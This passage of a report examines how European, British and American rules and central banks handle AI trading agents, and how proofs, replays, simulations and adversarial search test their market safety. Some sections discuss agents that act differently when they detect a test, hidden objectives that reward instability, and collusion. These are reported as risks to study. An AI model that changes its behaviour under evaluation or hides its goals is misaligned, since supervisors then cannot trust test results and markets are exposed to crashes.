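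Rules could avoid this problem by regulating how an agent sells instead of whether it sells. The agent could act on any news, but only as fast as buyers arrive, so the price would still reach its new level without the agent emptying the order book. European law partly takes this approach, since its test is whether trading is disorderly, not whether prices fall.

### The European rules

The main rules for trading algorithms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6. It adds technical detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must have testing methods that ensure the algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions" and continues to work effectively in stressed markets.

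Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than the market-range claim because it allows no δ and specifies no range. In practice it is much weaker, because the regulation sets no numerical threshold for disorder and each firm designs its own tests. Firms must run these tests separately from their live trading systems, but the regulation doesn't require the test market to react to the algorithm's orders. Without that reaction, a firm can't measure how its selling affects the price.

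The only stress tests with numerical requirements are for capacity. Once a year, a firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. An agent that sells every time prices fall would pass these tests as long as the firm's systems could handle the load.

The easiest provisions to enforce resemble the rate cap. A firm must set limits in advance on the price, value and number of an algorithm's orders and on its positions. It must block orders that are unusually large or priced outside a set range. It must also count how many times a strategy repeats and disable the system after a set number of repeats, until a staff member switches it back on.

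One requirement takes the state of the market into account, as the one-market claim does. Firms must adjust their market and credit risk limits as changes in price and liquidity alter their orders' effect on the market. These limits protect the firm's own capital, but a firm that followed the requirement closely would also reduce how much its agent could sell as bids disappeared.

The European Commission's regulation also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately. A market maker's unfilled orders include its bids, so cancelling them during a crash removes liquidity. Another article requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. A large market maker may be unable to cancel its orders immediately without creating such conditions. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive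 within five seconds of an event, but a person then has to decide what to do.

Finally, each firm must assess its own algorithms and controls every year. Its risk managers write a report on the assessment, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it. A supervisor can then inspect the report, but no outside body has to repeat the firm's tests.

### Algorithms that change by learning

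RTS 6 is written for algorithms that people change. A firm must record when each material change to its trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. When an agent updates its own weights every few seconds, no person makes the changes. If each update counts as substantial, someone has to authorize each one, which rules out continual learning during trading. If no update counts as substantial, then before the next annual assessment the agent could move far from the version the firm tested.

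In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, warned in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if each night's retraining makes an agent sell 1% more after a given fall than the version before it, no single update looks important, but after 250 trading days the agent sells 12 times as much. The firm therefore has to compare each version with the last one it fully tested.

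ESMA says firms should consider retesting an algorithm after changes such as retraining it, replacing an outside supplier, or altering how it decides on price, timing or quantity. For an LLM agent, these changes would seem to include a new model version and rewritten instructions. In the briefing, ESMA also tells firms to apply size limits both to a large order as a whole and to the pieces an algorithm divides it into, which prevents them from getting around a limit by splitting the order.

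The briefing is not binding, and ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. But ESMA still expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be hard with a neural network. The EU's AI Act adds little, because its list of high-risk uses, which the EU reviews every year, currently leaves out algorithmic trading.

### The British and American rules

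The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, so British firms have a similar duty not to contribute to disorderly trading. In August 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, published a review of compliance at ten firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most understood their obligations but had weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and the detection of market abuse. Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes that the review introduced no new rules.

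The FCA has proposed moving the related rules for trading venues into its own handbook and revoking another standard, RTS 8, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. RTS 8 covers the agreements under which algorithmic market makers promise an exchange to keep quoting for much of the day. It releases them in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility, so revoking it might make little difference in a crash.

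The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes further FCA guidance from 19 October, based on the regulator's observations of firms during the year. The FCA criticized firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their AI systems changed, and said that AI agents need continuous assurance. Under the guidance, firms should stress-test AI systems, understand how far they rely on a single model, and report serious AI failures and near-misses. The guidance covers all of finance and sets no limit on an agent's effect on prices.

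In the United States, the closest equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or give customers access to one. These brokers must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker must keep these controls under its direct authority and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital, which paid $12 million over its runaway orders in 2012.

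The American rule resembles the rate cap, although its main threshold is an amount of money rather than a selling speed. It protects the broker from losses and the market from errors. A deliberate sale within the customer's limits goes through whatever it does to the price. The rule does not require anyone to test the trading policy, so its controls do not become outdated, as a test result would, when the policy changes through learning. But a retrained agent can start trading without anyone having examined how it behaves in a falling market.

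None of these European, British or American rules requires a firm to show that the market would be safe if its competitors used similar agents.

### Where the authorities stand

Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall named herding as a possible future risk. If the Bank became worried, it would usually speak first to the firms involved and then to their regulators.

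In a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's January criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She pointed to the Bank's principles for managing the risks of banks' models, which apply to any technology, and to regular surveys of AI use. She agreed with the committee that stress tests specific to AI are valuable, and described scenario analysis and simulations of herding already under way. She also promised to keep the technology-neutral approach under review.

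By the end of June, Breeden was expressing more doubt about that approach. In her speech, she said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically oversee every action an agent takes, but she did not propose a replacement. Project Logos, the Bank's international simulation work, examines how language-model agents behave in a shared market. It comes closest to checking a joint-adoption claim.

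On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the world's largest economies, opened a consultation on 12 proposed "sound practices" for adopting AI (FSB, 2026). The practices are addressed to the boards and senior managers of financial institutions. They cover governance and the stages of developing and using an AI system, so they concern how each institution manages itself. Among other things, the FSB asked whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI, and requested more case studies from companies other than banks, including hedge funds and many trading firms. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* reports that a final version was due later in the year.

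A newer survey somewhat supports the view that the danger is not yet immediate. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarizes results that the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covers the whole financial sector and only the firms that chose to respond, so it gives little information about trading.

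### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

The British authorities are relying on existing rules for now. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach to AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all told the committee that existing frameworks already apply to AI. Legal 500 reports that the FCA told the committee on 13 October that its priority was to use its current powers fully.

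There is a good case for this position. A sale has the same price impact whether a neural network or a hand-written rule sends it, and the duty to avoid disorderly trading covers both. A rule that applied only to AI would need a definition of AI trading, and firms would have a reason to design systems that fall outside it. Limits set outside the model work even if no one understands the model. The FCA's review also suggests that firms don't yet fully meet the existing standards, in which case better enforcement might reduce risk more than new rules would.

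Some critics mainly want clearer rules. CNA's *UK regulator kicks off review on impact of AI on retail finance* quotes Tom Callaby, a lawyer at CMS, who argues that a lack of tailored rules and guidance has held some firms back from using AI. More guidance might address his complaint, which is not about a danger to markets.

A more serious objection for crashes is that the law regulates one firm at a time. The duty not to contribute to disorderly trading formally covers several firms selling at once, but no firm can check alone whether it is meeting that duty, because it doesn't know its competitors' policies.

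Some agents and companies may also fall outside the rules. Under ESMA's reading, using a program that only suggests trades to a person is not algorithmic trading if the program's output doesn't set any part of the order and execution isn't automated. Thousands of traders could sell on the same model's advice without being subject to the controls on algorithms. The company supplying the model may not be a financial firm.

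The UK can oversee important suppliers by designating them as critical third parties. The Treasury had not designated any when the April letters came out. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, reports that a minister expected the first decisions during 2026. But Breeden describes the regime's purpose as managing risks from a failure or disruption of the supplier's service, and a model that stays online and gives every customer the same reasonable advice to sell has not failed in that sense.

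Only some of these gaps need rules specific to AI. A joint-adoption test would have been just as useful for the portfolio insurers of 1987, who used hand-written formulas. Supervisors could run such a test on any large group of algorithms, since they can demand information from competing firms that the firms can't demand from one another. Agents that keep learning would need their own rule because, unlike fixed algorithms, they change without a programmer editing them. The rule would have to set how far an agent's policy may move from its last tested version before the firm must stop and test it again.

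## Can testing or proof show that an agent is safe for the market?

Retesting an agent after it changes is useful only if the test helps show whether the agent could contribute to a crash. A developer can prove facts about the agent's neural network, replay recorded trading days, run the agent in a simulated market, or search for conditions that make it fail. Proof gives the strongest guarantee, but mainly for the weakest claim in the previous section, that the agent's own orders stay under a cap. Simulation can test claims about the whole market, but the results are only as reliable as the simulated market.

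### Proving a limit on an agent's orders

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a given set. For a trading network, the set might contain every price fall between 0% and 2%, which is more than any test could try one by one.

An invented network with two inputs shows how such a proof works. Let f be the percentage fall in price over the last minute, between 0 and 2, and let d be the share of the usual bids that have disappeared, between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden units, which replace any negative result with zero:

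h₁ = max(0, f + d)

h₂ = max(0, f − d)

shares sold = 200h₁ − 100h₂

The quickest method is to track the range of each quantity. Since f + d lies between 0 and 3, h₁ does too. Since f − d lies between −1 and 2, h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The largest order these ranges allow is 200 × 3 − 100 × 0, or 600 shares. This bound is valid but too high, because h₁ reaches 3 only when f = 2 and d = 1, and h₂ is then 1, not 0.

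Splitting the inputs into two cases gives a better bound. If f is at least d, then h₂ equals f − d and the order simplifies to 100f + 300d, which is at most 500. If f is below d, then h₂ is zero, both inputs are at most 1, and the order is below 400. The network therefore sells at most 500 shares for any input in the set.

Verification software combines the two methods, splitting into cases only where the quick bound is too loose. Each hidden unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. They still proved safety properties of networks with 300 units each, designed for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

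Verification tools have improved since. An annual competition for neural-network verifiers, which the program α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The properties checked on networks of that size are usually modest, such as that changing a few pixels doesn't change the answer. Verification is realistic for a small reinforcement-learning policy that takes a few dozen market figures as input, but not for a large language model, because it has billions of parameters and its inputs include any headline that someone might write. A firm that uses a large language model can still verify the ordinary code that caps the model's orders.

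Even a correct proof about a neural network may not hold on a real computer if it ignores rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) presents inputs that violate supposedly proven properties for this reason.

In finance, researchers have mostly verified the software of trading venues. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (Passmore and Ignatovich, 2017) describes checking the rules that venues use to rank and match orders. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (Natarajan, Sarswat and Singh, 2021) presents a matching program with a machine-checked proof and compares the program's output with real exchange data to look for violations. Matching rules suit formal verification because people write them by hand and agree on what they should do. Proofs about learned trading policies are much rarer.

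A developer who only wants to cap orders at 500 shares doesn't need to verify the network, since a line of code can block larger orders. Verification is more useful for showing that small changes in the market cause only small changes in orders. Hall's worry about sudden switches from "buy" to "strong sell" came from a 2014 image-recognition experiment in which a change invisible to people made a network label a panda as a gibbon with very high confidence. In the invented network, raising f by 0.01 percentage points adds at most two shares to the order, so no such switch can happen for the stated inputs.

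### From one agent to the market

The guarantee covers only those inputs, and a crash is likely to produce others. After a 9% fall with no bids left, the hypothetical network would sell 1,200 shares. The developer could prove a bound for a wider range of inputs, but that bound would be higher.

The proof also covers only the agent, while a crash depends on everyone else. Suppose the share trades at about $100, so that a one-dollar fall is about 1%. By the same argument as before, each extra dollar of fall makes the network sell at most 200 more shares. With a price impact of $0.0004 per share, one agent adds 0.08 to the loop gain, the further fall that each dollar of fall causes. Twelve such agents bring it to 0.96, and a thirteenth takes it past one, where the fall feeds itself. If half the bids vanish and the price impact doubles, seven agents are enough. (This ignores the network's reaction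 to the missing bids, which would make things worse.)

Only the figure of 200 shares came from the proof. The price impact and the number of agents are facts about the market, so inspecting the network can't reveal them. A proof can assume limits on both and show that the loop gain stays below one, much as the theorems about retraining assume limits on how far a model shifts its own data. Someone then has to check that those limits hold in the real market, including on its worst day.

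### Replaying recorded markets

Firms can instead test an agent on real data. *JAX-LOB* (Frey, Sapora and colleagues, 2023) describes market replay, which feeds historical order messages into a simulated order book and adds the agent's own orders. The agent's sales use up recorded bids, so the test captures the immediate cost of a large order. But the recorded messages keep arriving as they did on the day, whatever the agent does.

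Suppose that during a replay of recorded orders, the agent sells 2,000 shares into the order book from the first section, and the best bid drops from $100 to $99. Nobody made that sale on the recorded day, so a second later the next recorded bid still arrives at $100 and the price recovers. In a live market, that buyer might have lowered the bid after seeing the fall, and owners with stop-losses at $99.50 would have sold. The recording doesn't include their sales because the price never got that low. Replay therefore leaves out the reactions that let an agent deepen a crash, and will usually make the agent look safer than it is.

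Replaying a real crash does not show how other traders would have reacted to an agent's orders. In a replay of 6 May 2010 with a few extra sellers, the recorded buyers would still return after the five-second halt, even though the extra selling might have kept them away in reality. The choice of historical data also matters. Hall recalls that Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that almost collapsed in 1998, calculated its risk from data that did not reach back to the turbulent markets of 1987.

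LLM agents have a further advantage in replays, because their training text may describe what happened next. *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, a newsletter post by harbourfrontquant, summarizes a paper showing that reported trading performance can collapse when the test period falls after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. A model that recognizes the afternoon of 6 May might keep trading normally because its training text included the fact that prices recovered within minutes. Removing names and dates would help, unless the model can recognize the event from the pattern of prices.

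Replay is still useful for reviewing updates. If a new version sells twice as much as the old one in the same recorded crash, that difference is important even if the firm doesn't know how the sales would have affected the price.

### Building a market that reacts

To estimate an agent's effect on the price, developers need a simulated market in which other traders respond to its orders. Any such simulator consists mainly of a matching engine, which follows an exchange's rules, and a source of orders.

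The engine is the easier part of a market simulation. The simulator JAX-LOB can add, cancel and match orders, and at equal prices it fills the earliest order first. It runs on graphics processors and handles thousands of order books in parallel. In one comparison on the same hardware, an agent trained at 550 steps a second with JAX-LOB and 74 with a conventional simulator. This speed makes it practical to repeat a test thousands of times.

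Realistic traders are much harder to simulate. JAX-LOB can accept orders from any source, but Frey and colleagues trained their agent on recorded orders, which can't react to the agent's trades. They describe earlier work that mixed recorded orders with programmed traders, but those traders followed a rather simple momentum rule. Frey and colleagues think the main weakness of agent-based markets is that it's hard to make the traders behave realistically.

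Wheeler and Varner (2023), in *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations*, simulate a complete market with four kinds of trader. One kind chooses its holdings at random and buys and sells immediately. Another posts orders at random distances from the current price. The other two are ordinary market makers and market makers that learn from experience how to earn a profit while limiting risk.

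Most developers then calibrate their market, adjusting settings such as how often each group trades until the output resembles real data. Wheeler and Varner skipped this step and derived their settings from first principles. They judged realism by checking for stylized facts, which are statistical patterns found in many real markets. For example, extreme price moves are more common than under a bell curve, and turbulent periods tend to cluster. Their market reproduced several of the usual patterns but not all.

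That may be enough for studying ordinary trading, but two features would bias a crash test. Wheeler and Varner included the learning market makers partly to prevent excessive volatility, and they let market makers hold negative cash, so these traders can keep buying after their money runs out. An agent that passed a test in this market would have had help from buyers who might be missing in a real crash.

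Newer simulators learn the behaviour of the whole market from data. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on records of individual orders to generate the next order from the previous ones, including any that a user inserts, so the simulated market can respond to a trading agent. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common set of tests for such models. The tests compare real and generated data on the gap between bids and offers, the number of waiting orders, the time between messages, and how prices respond to particular events. The last comparison is the most relevant to crashes, but these models still have to extrapolate when an agent sells more than anyone did in the training data.

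Researchers can also use language models to play the other traders, but studies differ on how closely the models behave like people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) finds that they do not reproduce the large bubbles people create, and warns against using them as substitutes for human traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) report that LLM agents in a simulated auction show classic patterns of human trading behaviour. A developer can't assume that either result will hold for a different model and prompt.

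In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a bulletin on their fund experiments, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) conclude that stability may depend as much on an AI system's architecture as on economic conditions. A simulator that models rival firms with the wrong type of learning algorithm could therefore give the wrong answer even if it models the economy correctly.

### Why a realistic ordinary day isn't enough

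Two simulators can match ordinary price data equally well but give very different results for a crash. Suppose both contain the value traders from Wang and Saxena's market, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. In simulator A, the traders follow this rule however low the price goes. In simulator B, they have limited cash and never buy more than 240 shares a second, the amount they buy at $97.

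As long as the price stays above $97, simulators A and B produce identical trades and get the same score on every statistical test. They differ if someone then sells 733 shares a second for five minutes, as in Wang and Saxena's outside crash. In A, the price settles about $9.20 lower, as it did there. In B, buyers take 240 shares a second, leaving 493 without a buyer, and the price keeps falling until the seller stops. Another year of ordinary data would not show which simulator is right.

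A better check is whether the simulator reproduces a crash that its developers did not use for calibration. Gao and colleagues' simulation of the 2010 crash is a step in this direction. But few crashes are well documented, and simulators with several adjustable settings could reproduce the same price path for different reasons. Developers can make the check harder to pass by comparing who traded as well as how the price moved. The 2010 records show how large a position each group of traders held and who bought from whom, so a simulator whose market makers absorb 20,000 contracts would fail even if its prices matched.

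Supervisors could also require an agent to pass safety tests in several simulators that all fit the available evidence but make different assumptions about buyers in a crash. If the agent is safe in one simulator and dangerous in another, supervisors at least know which fact about the market they need to find out.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the simulator is sound and the agent completes n runs without a crash. If each run has the same crash probability, p, and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n clean runs would occur only 5% of the time:

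(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a crash | 95% upper bound on crash probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Wang and Saxena ran each setting of their simulated market 50 times, which is enough to show that unrestricted agents crash it in most runs. But where a control prevented every crash, the true probability of a crash could still be as high as 6%. Each run also began with a shock. If such shocks occur on one day in 100, a 6% chance of a crash after a shock means a 0.06% chance on any given day. The simulation doesn't show how often shocks occur, so estimating that requires separate evidence.

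One crash in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the crash rate from 0.1% to 0.16%. The developer would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no second crash, to bring the bound back to 0.1%.

The formula also fails if the developer keeps testing new versions until one passes. A version with a 6% crash probability per run has a 4.5% chance of completing 50 runs without a crash. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. The final version therefore needs to be tested again on runs that weren't used to choose it.

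The calculation so far bounds the probability of any crash, but a supervisor wants to know how much the agent adds to it. The most efficient way to measure this is to run each simulated day twice, once with the agent and once without. If no day in n pairs crashes only when the agent is present, 3/n is also an upper bound on the probability the agent adds. Unrelated runs of the two markets would take far longer, because the developer would need about 12,000 of each to distinguish a crash rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%.

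For LLM agents, the amount of computation required limits testing. A group of 400 agents that decide every four minutes makes 6,000 decisions in a simulated hour, so 3,000 runs require 18 million calls to the model. Wang and Saxena avoid most of these calls by using measured probabilities, but their method can't show how a model would respond to a situation they didn't measure.

Waiting for evidence from live trading is even less practical. Showing that the chance of a crash is below one in a thousand per day requires 3,000 trading days without a crash, or about 12 years, and neither the agent nor the market may change in any important way during that time.

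More simulated runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. In the example with two simulators, an agent could complete a million runs in A without causing a collapse and still cause one in B. The 3/n bound applies only to the simulator used for the runs, and nobody has a comparable formula for the probability that the simulator is wrong.

### Searching for the worst case

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one scenario in 100,000 makes the agent crash the market, 3,000 random runs have only a 3% chance of including one. In an adversarial search, the tester looks for these scenarios deliberately. The tester varies the size and speed of an outside sale, the number of bids, or the wording of a headline, keeps the changes that deepen the price fall, and varies them again. The tester can also train a second agent whose reward is the damage it causes.

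This is the first of Hall's three proposals for stress-testing trading agents, and it reflects his concern that neural networks may respond abruptly. Such abrupt responses also limit what the search can find. If price falls get gradually worse near the dangerous scenario, a search can follow that trend and find the scenario in perhaps a few hundred runs. If the agent behaves well until it receives one exact combination of inputs, the search has no trend to follow and does little better than chance.

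Ordinary testing missed a serious weakness in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than the best people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo. It won more than 97% of their games, although human amateurs could easily beat it. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without overcoming the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

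A crash found this way proves that the agent can fail in that simulator, and the developer can then judge whether the scenario is plausible. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because the agent may have no such weakness or the tester may have needed a better method, more time or a wider range of scenarios. Someone who tested KataGo with a weaker adversary would have wrongly concluded that it had no such weakness.

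Hall's second proposal is to use stress tests to find out what an agent is trying to do, as well as whether it makes money and stays solvent. Testers would look for any hidden part of its objective that rewards instability. For instance, they could expose the agent to increasingly large outside sales and record how much it sells in response to each. An agent like Hall's imagined "Flo" might sell only when the outside sale is large enough to exploit.

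Software that explains a network's decisions is a weaker substitute for such tests. Hall notes that one simplified explanation can fit several subtly different networks, and that one network can have several explanations. A plausible explanation of why the agent sold yesterday may therefore fail to predict what it will do in a crash. Hall holds managers responsible for any difference between a model and its simplified explanation, because they chose the more complex model.

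### When a passed test stops applying

A proof or a set of clean runs applies to one version of the agent. If the weights change overnight, the developer has to repeat the proof and can't add yesterday's 3,000 runs to today's. Hall's third proposal is to keep testing, because an agent may forget what it learned and other agents may change it by influencing its learning, which he calls "opponent shaping."

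Other traders can invalidate a test even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent that always sells after a 3% fall passes a test in a market of simulated traders with fixed strategies. Once the agent is in use, a rival's learning program may learn to push the price down 3%, set off a large sale and profit from it. The test market contained no trader with this strategy because the strategy made no money until the agent arrived. Developers can let simulated rivals train against the agent before measuring its safety. This is more realistic, but it covers only the strategies those rivals learn.

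The agent may also act differently because it is being tested. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that in June 2026 Breeden referred to evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing and in real life. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test higher 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

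A simulated market offers a model with this ability many clues that it is being tested. The company may not exist, the shocks may arrive at regular intervals, and the instructions may mention a simulation. This doesn't establish that a trading model would hide its behaviour. But a reinforcement-learning agent can behave differently in testing and in a real market even if it has no concept of a test. If order sizes in the simulator are unusually regular, its policy may depend on that regularity, and its behaviour may change when it meets real orders.

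Brunnermeier (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*. He argues that AI agents may represent the world in ways people can't translate into their own concepts, which would prevent outsiders from verifying the agents' objectives or detecting misalignment. If he is right, Hall's search for hidden objectives could never be conclusive. Supervisors could still measure how many shares an agent sells in a given situation, but without understanding why, they would have less reason to expect the same behaviour in a new situation.

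The obvious response is to test under more realistic conditions, but each method gives up something else.

| Test | Real prices and news | Others react to the agent | Effect of many agents visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, from the past | No | No |
| Shadow trading | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated market | No | Yes, as programmed | Yes, as programmed |
| Small live trial | Yes | Yes | No |

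In shadow trading, the agent receives live data and makes decisions, but the firm does not send its orders to the exchange. The test is hard to distinguish from real use, but it does not affect the price. In a live trial with a few small accounts, the market does respond to the orders, but they are too small to show what thousands of accounts would do.

Financial firms also have little experience with independent agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives further results from the British survey of financial firms published in October. Of the respondents, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, for trading or anything else.

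### Testing competitors together

Showing that the market stays safe when many firms use similar agents requires a test that includes those firms. None of them wants to show its agent's policy to competitors, who could copy it or trade against it. The Bank of England has already found a way around this problem for decisions made by people.

The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to the same imaginary crisis. In the scenario, a sudden rise in geopolitical tension moved markets sharply for ten business days, and a hedge fund defaulted. The first round began in November 2023, according to the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. The Bank then combined the answers and ran a second round that accounted for how the firms' actions had affected one another. This let firms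 respond to the combined result without seeing each other's plans.

The Bank of England's final report (2024) concluded that the firms' collective actions amplified the initial shock. Sales and purchases of British government bonds roughly balanced, but further sales would quickly have exceeded what the banks were willing to buy. Firms wanted to sell sterling corporate bonds much faster than others would buy them, and that market suddenly became illiquid. Many firms had also counted on short-term loans that the banks said they did not intend to provide. Testing each firm separately could not have uncovered that mismatch. In *The SWES*, a speech on the results, Foulger (2024) emphasized that actions that are rational for each firm can together create a risk for all of them.

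The Bank stressed that the outcome was not a forecast and that a different shock or different starting positions would have changed it. The exercise also took well over a year and relied on firms to predict their own behaviour. Learned agents would reduce both problems. A firm could run its agent on the scenario and submit the orders it produces, and software could repeat the cycle of orders and new prices the hundreds of times needed to simulate a flash crash.

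Firms in countries whose supervisors don't share such data can use cryptography instead of having one supervisor collect the orders. Suppose the agents of firms A, B and C would sell 20,000, 35,000 and 5,000 shares. A adds a secret random number, say 71,000, to its sales and passes the total of 91,000 to B. B adds its own sales and passes 126,000 to C, which adds its sales and returns 131,000 to A. A subtracts the random number and announces combined sales of 60,000. The organizer lowers the simulated price accordingly and starts the next round. In this simple version, A and C could work out B's sales by comparing the total A sent with the total C received, but stronger protocols prevent this. The method can show that the agents jointly cause a crash, and it keeps their policies secret, but it does not identify which agent to change.

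The Bank of England is studying AI agents themselves in Project Logos, which it runs with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a page last updated on 4 June, describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of rule-based managers and study which conditions make decisions more or less correlated. According to Computer Weekly, Breeden said the central banks want to know which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding.

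According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers will also examine amplification under stress and explore ways to influence the agents' behaviour. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report with observations, measures and ideas for further experiments. Business Quarter still described the project as under way on 27 November and gave no findings.

Interest in the results has grown in the meantime. On 12 November, Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) that Hall had warned of collusion, greater volatility and a threat to the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

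As described, Logos would show how certain language models divide money between assets in a simulated market built by central banks. It does not cover reinforcement-learning agents or trading within fractions of a second, and it is not planned to produce a pass mark for commercial agents. To use it to test whether agents are safe together, supervisors would have to add the agents firms use, check the simulated buyers against evidence from past crashes, and repeat the exercise as the agents change.
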